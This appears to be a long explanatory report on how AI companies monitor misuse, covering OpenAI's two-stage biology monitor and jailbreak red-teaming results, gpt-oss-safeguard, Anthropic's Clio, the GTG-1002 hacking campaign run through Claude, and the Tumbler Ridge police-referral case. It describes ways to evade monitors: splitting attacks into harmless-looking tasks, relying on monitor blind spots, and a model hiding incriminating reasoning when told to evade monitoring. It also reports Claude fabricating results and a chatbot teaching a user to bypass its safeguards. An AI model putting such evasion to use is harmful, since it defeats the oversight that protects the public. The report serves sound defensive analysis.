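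Recall also does not measure the risk that a user could collect individually harmless answers and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI judged this risk low based on a quiz in which people without a biology background answered questions about making abrin or anthrax. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they scored about the same either way. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and each quiz lasted an hour, so it is weak evidence about what a determined person could assemble in a month.

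Teran praised the design as thoughtful and proactive in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme. A more sceptical outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, concluded from OpenAI's own figures that the safeguards were moderately robust and that sophisticated users might well be better at getting past them than the test prompts were.

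### What testers and users got past it

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of the agent over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. OpenAI let the institute see the policy text and the monitor's written reasoning, which ordinary attackers cannot see. FAR.AI, a research organisation that OpenAI invited to test the agent, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. FAR.AI considered the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure.

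OpenAI used the same two monitoring models for GPT-5 and did not repeat the recall tests. Nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biological fields attacked the new combination and reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI considered three of these useful to a weapon-maker and found that the monitor would have blocked them. On a public red-teaming platform, participants got harmful content out of the model in 277 of 28,367 attempts. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The UK institute, again with inside information, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI began patching it and argued that an outsider trying to develop it would have triggered enough flags to be banned first.

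These results suggest that the monitor is most useful when the model itself fails to refuse, and that its effectiveness depends partly on attackers not knowing the policy.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers, and OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. The company suspended the accounts involved.

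Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that OpenAI said most of the queries concerned poisons, and that the Journal did not fully explain how the company detected them. So it is unclear whether the monitor failed or the policy allowed the answers. A biology classifier might not escalate a question about a common poison. OpenAI did identify these users, which means its later review caught something its real-time checks had let through. People still dispute whether the guides gave anyone more information than a library book would have.

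### The monitor in late 2026

OpenAI has kept the two stages and rebuilt parts of both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitor that covers chemistry and hacking as well as biology. The first stage now combines an updated version of the older topic classifier with activation classifiers, which work on the model's internal activations as Anthropic's probes do. The system escalates a conversation to the second stage if any of these classifiers flags it. This should catch more harmful text, but it also sends more harmless text to the second stage, which uses more compute.

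For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also run while the model writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and then either continues the answer or stops it.

OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. It now also measures the two stages end to end, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. This is better than multiplying two figures from different test sets.

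SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the safeguards with a set of prompts called BioTIER. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. This means it failed to refuse about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but turned away nearly five times as many harmless ones. It may still be behind the leading models, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the best above 90% on high-risk prompts. Not every failure to refuse produces a dangerous answer, and SecureBio found that the risk in these answers varied.

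OpenAI's enforcement has also become more graduated. The company can watch an account more closely, move it to stricter blocking or invite the user to apply for its trusted access programme for biology research. It reserves suspensions and bans for more worrying cases. As with Anthropic's verification programme, approved organisations get help with some dual-use work that the monitor would otherwise block.

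OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that the others can limit the damage if it fails. OpenAI published the post after restructuring its research environment in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. The post is mostly about models that misbehave, but one of its points also applies to misuse. A monitor works well only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. If that trend continues, FAR.AI's 2025 warning will become more serious, and a biology monitor will have to rely more on the model's answer itself.

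### Trained classifiers and models that read the policy

The two stages are detectors built in different ways. A conventional classifier learns to tell allowed texts from forbidden ones using thousands of examples labelled by people or other models, without being given the rule. If the company changes the rule, someone has to produce new labels, retrain the classifier and test it again.

A policy-reading model receives the rule as text along with the item it has to judge, reasons about how the rule applies, and then gives a verdict. If a marketplace that allows adverts for kitchen knives decides to forbid folding knives, its staff can add a sentence to the policy and use the new version at once. The staff also get a written explanation with each verdict, which helps them find badly worded rules.

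OpenAI calls its internal model of this kind Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the company trained it on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgments. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and more computing power to apply them, and an editable policy suits that practice.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that changing a policy takes hours instead of weeks with a model that reads the policy directly. The difference is smaller for a company that can generate its own training data, as Anthropic does from its constitution. Policy changes still need testing, because a new sentence in a long policy can change verdicts on items its author never considered.

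The main drawback is the computing power required. A small classifier processes each text once, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of words before reaching a verdict. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of its total computing power in some recent launches. This is a maximum and covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how much the biology monitor uses. It explains why OpenAI first runs a topic classifier that needs little computing power.

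### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released two policy-reading models that anyone may download, modify and use commercially. The larger, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. It fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, as TechInformed reported.

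OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the general-purpose gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from. In the main test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The other two tests used older public moderation datasets and were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall.

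| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first test is severe, so scores below 50% are less poor than they look. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. The safety training helped most on this test, adding 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with two to four on the older sets. The small model does almost as well as the large one. Every model in the comparison is OpenAI's own, so the results do not show how the two compare with other companies'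 detectors.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than these models, particularly for complex risks, and that the models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. To limit the delay and expense of its own Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what it examines, and sometimes runs it in the background while the user reads the answer.

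In the same evaluations, OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy, so moderators shouldn't treat it as a faithful record of why the model reached a verdict. When a message tried to trick the model into disobeying its instructions, the small model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, which is not the intended use, but the result is still relevant because moderation models constantly handle text from people who want to fool them.

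Evidence on other languages is indirect, because OpenAI tested the models on a translated general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, which measures comprehension rather than moderation. At the highest reasoning setting, the large model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, and the small one scored 52.6% in Yoruba. A model that scores this low in a language will probably misjudge slang and veiled threats in it, so a company with Yoruba-speaking users would need to test the model on their messages before using it.

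### What a small company can build

Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is the best-known open alternative. It is a series of Llama language models that Meta fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify conversations as "safe" or "unsafe". If a conversation is unsafe, Llama Guard also returns a code for the type of harm. It writes no reasoning, so it is faster per item than a reasoning model of similar size. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts images, which gpt-oss-safeguard does not. Developers can edit the list of harms in the prompt, so the two kinds of detector overlap, but Llama Guard's training centres on Meta's standard list.

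ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up in February 2025 with $27 million, works on the surrounding software. According to Maginative, ROOST aims to supply moderation consoles, policy templates and test sets so that smaller platforms don't each have to build their own. It started a community for users of open safety models when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, covers how to write a policy, how long to make it and how to feed the model's verdicts into a moderation system.

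With these parts, a small company could copy the basic design of OpenAI's monitor. It would write its rules in plain language, run a filter that needs little compute over all messages, send the suspicious ones to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and pass the hardest cases to a person. Some of the connecting code already exists. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool that puts a company's written policy in the model's system prompt and converts the answer into a verdict of "violation" or "safe".

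The filter makes this practical by reducing the number of messages the model has to judge. If a hypothetical service received a million messages a day and the model took three seconds for each, one at a time, judging them all would keep about 35 graphics cards busy around the clock. If the filter passed on 2% of the messages, one card could judge them in under 17 hours.

A small company that wanted to screen for weapons work would mainly lack knowledge. OpenAI has published the headings of its biological policy but gives the full text only to selected testers, and it added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard. The small company would have to write its own definition of a dangerous answer, probably without a virologist on staff. It would also need labelled examples from its own traffic to measure the system's recall and false positive rate, and someone to investigate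 the accounts the system flags.

The open models have stayed close to OpenAI's own practice. In September 2026, OpenAI described the second stage of GPT-6 Astra's monitor as a specially trained reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, though outsiders cannot download that reasoner.

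## Anthropic's investigation of a hacking campaign run through Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. The hackers had split their attacks into small technical tasks, and according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each task looked legitimate on its own. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack like this even if it judges every exchange correctly.

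Less serious misuse raises the same problem. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

Reading requests together helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an intruder, and each of the intruder's requests is only twice as likely to come from an intruder as from an ordinary programmer. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account is hostile after *n* of them are

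odds = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ.

The odds that a user is an intruder rather than an ordinary programmer are 1 to 50,000 after one request and about 10 to 1 after 20. This method can't reliably distinguish intruders from penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. A tester's requests may resemble an intruder's from start to finish, so an investigator needs other information, such as whether the owner agreed to the test.

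### Clio: patterns across many accounts

Anthropic's Clio searches for patterns across large numbers of conversations. A Claude model first extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and the task the user wanted done (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software turns the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and uses it to sort the conversations into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short summary. Analysts then browse the clusters on a map instead of reading the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

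To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio matched them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, which is easier than recognising a topic that a user has disguised.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Anthropic instructs the models to leave private details out of both the conversation descriptions and the cluster summaries. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the remaining summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. When the researchers checked the results for 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

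Anthropic's searches for misuse, which can lead to bans, lack some of the privacy protections that apply to its research into how people use Claude. For these searches, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. It can also trace the results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see the results.

In one of these searches, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

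Clio can find only behaviour that recurs across many conversations, so it is of little use against a single very dangerous user. Its clusters can also be wrong or too broad. Tamkin and colleagues treat them as leads for human investigators, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

An outside test has since cast doubt on the privacy protections. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio loaded with invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights.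 It also reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they simulated.

### Summaries of one account, and leads from outside

Hierarchical summarization examines a single account in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the version Anthropic built for Claude's computer-use tool. One exchange with that tool can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, but its summary takes only a few hundred, so a Claude model can assess hundreds of exchanges at once. The model writes a report on the account that describes the types of use, rates the potential harm and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions.

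A human reviewer reads the report first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is an important check because the model chose the cited exchanges to support its conclusion.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the exchange was harmful, and 98% complete enough. They also compared the ratings of whole accounts with reviewers' decisions but published no figures for that comparison, although the account ratings help determine whom reviewers investigate. The model has also flagged harms that its instructions do not list, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

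Both tools depend on Anthropic's own records. Its threat intelligence staff compare spikes in an account's activity with typical usage, and check what they find against industry reports and public code repositories. Anthropic also monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

Some leads come from investigators outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account in the Central African Republic that used Claude to produce Russian propaganda for a local radio station. Most of the texts could have passed for the work of a local journalist. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that had investigated the station's links to the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

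### Ten days in September

Anthropic noticed the hackers' activity in mid-September 2025. It did not name the tool that detected the attack, but said the attack was detected because it was sustained. Until then, the hackers had avoided notice partly by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic's staff used Claude to analyse much of the data. They concluded with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

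Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it understood the whole operation. Waiting might have taught investigators more, but would have let the intrusions continue. Banning an account doesn't remove intruders who are already inside a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, so it was important to warn the victims as well.

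Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The table sets out what it told the public.

| | Disclosed | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | About 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies | Their names |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" | The exact number |
| Claude's share of the work | 80% to 90% | How Anthropic calculated it |
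| Bans | The accounts it linked to the campaign | How many there were |
| Notifications | Affected organisations "as appropriate", authorities and industry partners | Which ones, and when |
| New detection | Better classifiers for hacking; prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early | How much more they catch |

In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, and decided what to take. Anthropic inferred from the pace and volume of Claude's activity that Claude did most of the rest. At its peak, this activity reached thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.

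Claude's 80% to 90% share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was between 86% and 99%. Its share of the important decisions was much smaller. Neither measure includes the time people spent building the software that directed Claude.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

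The case also influenced what Anthropic's detectors look for. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse. They mapped each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but had used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used. It stood out because its software linked the techniques into a continuous operation with little human help. A detector that only counted techniques would have ranked the group as fairly ordinary. Anthropic has therefore been developing signals for long sequences of autonomous actions, which the catalogue does not yet cover.

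### What security researchers objected to

Security researchers criticised the November report within days, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. The technology news site The Stack reported blunter reactions from a consultant, who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist known as djnn, who complained that readers could verify very little of it.

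Other critics thought Anthropic had overstated how autonomous the campaign was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts suspected the company of playing down the human role. Murray was wary because Anthropic's report implied that the hackers had got more reliable work out of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than users typically do. He also suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

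Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta published open models. Even if Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, that would not show that it invented the campaign.

According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, both Anthropic and outside experts acknowledged that effective AI-driven attacks still needed skilled people. This makes "autonomous" a generous description, even if Claude did most of the routine work.

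Anthropic now shares more of the kind of evidence that was missing. The 2026 analysis supplied some of the technical mapping that djnn had wanted, and Guru and colleagues say that the company regularly shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, though this doesn't help a small business that isn't one of those partners. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic publicly released indicators for several other operations, including domain names and internet addresses.

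Outsiders still cannot check the percentage for the 2025 campaign because they do not have the logs. But it has become harder to doubt that AI could carry out so much of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, lone activists and state groups working the same way. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. The confirmed damage in that campaign, however, came from the part the hacker carried out manually.

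### What the companies' threat reports count

Anthropic's 13-page report on GTG-1002 covered one campaign. The company's September 2026 report has 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and covers seven areas of misuse, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases does not show how common misuse is.

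In the study of 832 banned accounts, which covered the year ending in March 2026, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. But the researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

OpenAI and Google also publish cases. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI mapped attackers' behaviour to the MITRE catalogue, which Anthropic did not do in its report the following month. According to The Stack, the malware work that OpenAI described was fairly basic. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) recounts that Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations. But Google judged existing AI attack tools to be not very successful and still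 in testing, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. This is a more modest picture than Anthropic gave in the same month, but the two are compatible because Google was assessing a range of tools and Anthropic was describing the most serious case it had found.

These cases don't show what share of all attacks involves AI. They also can't simply be added together, because an attacker who uses several companies' models may appear in more than one report. An AI company can read the requests sent to its own model, but it often has to rely on others to learn what happened to the victims. Security firms can examine what happened to the victims but can't see the attacker's requests to a model. Volexity, a firm that investigates intrusions, concluded in October 2025 that one group was using language models, based on the pace and variety of the attacks and some nonsensical decisions.

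### Where banning accounts stops working

A ban works best when the account belongs to the attacker and is hard to replace. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several cases where neither was true. In May 2026 the company banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's abilities. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

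Stolen API keys create a different problem. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only other people's keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, which weakens any method that judges an account as a whole. Disabling a stolen key also interrupts the work of the customer who owns it.

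Resellers also make accounts harder to interpret. One account Anthropic investigated was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a summary of its activity would have combined all their work. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

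In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated penetration-testing tools, and some had broken into systems or disabled services. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, they combined these tools with cheap, efficient open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

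When attackers run an open model themselves, its developer has no account to ban and no conversations to summarise. Attackers who buy resold access do leave records with the developer, but under the name of the reseller or a theft victim. If the developer bans that account, they can go to another reseller.

Account enforcement may still keep some attackers away from the strongest models. The malicious hacking cases that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 involved only models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on those two models. Another reason may be that Fable was available to the public for only about two of those nine months.

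When a developer cannot stop attackers, the organisations they target have to. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the recent attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than new vulnerabilities. AI tools found these weaknesses within minutes, when they might previously have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation can fix a weak password without knowing which model the attacker used.

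## The Tumbler Ridge account: when monitoring should lead to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and decided not to tell the police. People have since disputed when a company that bans a user should also report them.

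### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account when the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 20 February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave a fuller account six days later in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

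Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises the account of the Journal's anonymous sources, who said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it considered a referral. British Columbia, which has sued the company, alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled it. O'Leary's letter does not identify who made the final decision.

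Van Rootselaar also opened a second account after OpenAI banned her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but that it discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

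The second account may matter more than the first. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington State with conspiracy, and allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed the attack in private messages starting in November 2025. If the plan took shape that late, OpenAI's reviewers may have been right when they found no imminent plan in June. Any later signs in ChatGPT would have been in an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

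Outsiders have little evidence for judging the June decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history. That month an American journalist revealed some of the conversations in Mother Jones. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist found ChatGPT's answers had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, the failure lay in the model's answers as well as in the decision about the police.

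### From automated flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles possible violence. The table compares this process with what happened to Van Rootselaar's account.

| Step | OpenAI's process in April 2026 | Van Rootselaar's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists look for signs of a violation | An automated system detected it |
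| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time | Staff found that it broke the usage policy |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones | OpenAI closed it in June 2025 but missed the second account |
| Deeper investigation | In a small share of cases, staff assess the risk using structured criteria | OpenAI considered a referral |
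| Referral | OpenAI tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting |

It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a police referral than for a ban. A ban depends on what the user has already done, and the company can reverse it on appeal, while a referral depends on a prediction about what the user will do away from the computer, and nobody can take back a police visit. But if reviewers ban someone because they are worried, though not worried enough to call the police, they won't see the next message, which might have shown whether a referral was warranted. They then depend on the system that detects returning users, which failed in this case.

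### The old threshold and the new one

CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company still uses the words "imminent and credible" but has changed the evidence it requires. According to O’Leary, reviewers now allow for the possibility that a user about to commit violence never mentions a target, a means or a time to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

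OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the work may have started before the shooting. A looser rule helps only with new flags unless someone also reviews old ones, and the letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned without a referral. OpenAI does promise a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

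Canadian ministers were not satisfied. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon had seen no detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

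OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without earlier totals, readers cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency government requests for user data, but these are not warnings that OpenAI sent on its own initiative.

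### The case for reporting more people

The police can combine a warning with information that an AI company doesn't have. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI presumably knew none of this, and the police did not know about the conversations. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the shooting, so a warning from OpenAI might have affected the decision to return them. Whether this would have saved anyone is uncertain, partly because accounts conflict on whether she used any of the returned guns.

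Some of the people referred to police do seem to have been dangerous. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded places she often went. Police arrested him after OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His case is weak evidence for a lower threshold, because he had named a victim and a deadline and so would probably have met even the old one.

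### The case against

Planned killings are so rare that mistaken reports could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users were planning to kill someone and had given some sign of it in their chats. A process that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless users would report about 10,000 harmless people to the police, more than 100 for each dangerous person reported.

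OpenAI evidently reports far fewer people than that. Even if every one of 200 referrals had been a mistake, OpenAI would have wrongly reported only about one user in five million that quarter. The small total limits the harm to innocent users, but it doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

OpenAI argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, and that reporting too readily raises privacy concerns. Van Rootselaar was 17 when the company banned her, so she was the kind of user this restraint was meant to protect.

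A case in Brazil shows how severely a referral can affect someone whom no court has convicted. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before the date he had chosen, according to ABC Color's *Cómo ChatGPT detectó el plan de un padre* (2026). They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances. He spent 54 days in custody and went home with an electronic tag, but as of September prosecutors had not charged him. Brazilian law doesn't usually punish preparation alone.

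The farmer's lawyer says the farmer was talking nonsense and committed no crime, and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. This is a serious gap, because a violent sentence may mean something different if the chatbot had invited a story or encouraged a fantasy. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reports that legal experts share this concern and specialists in digital law want clear rules limiting intervention to direct and concrete threats. Still, if the police were right about the plan, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

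The privacy objection also applies to people OpenAI never reports. To find 200 cases, its software has to scan conversations on a vast scale, and its staff have to read some that turn out to be harmless. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. If they come to think an angry or desperate message could bring the police, some will stop writing such messages, and ChatGPT won't be able to calm them down or direct them to help. Others may move to an open model on their own computer, where no company is watching. Nobody has published a good measurement of how many users would react in these ways, so it is hard to weigh these effects against the attacks a lower threshold might prevent.

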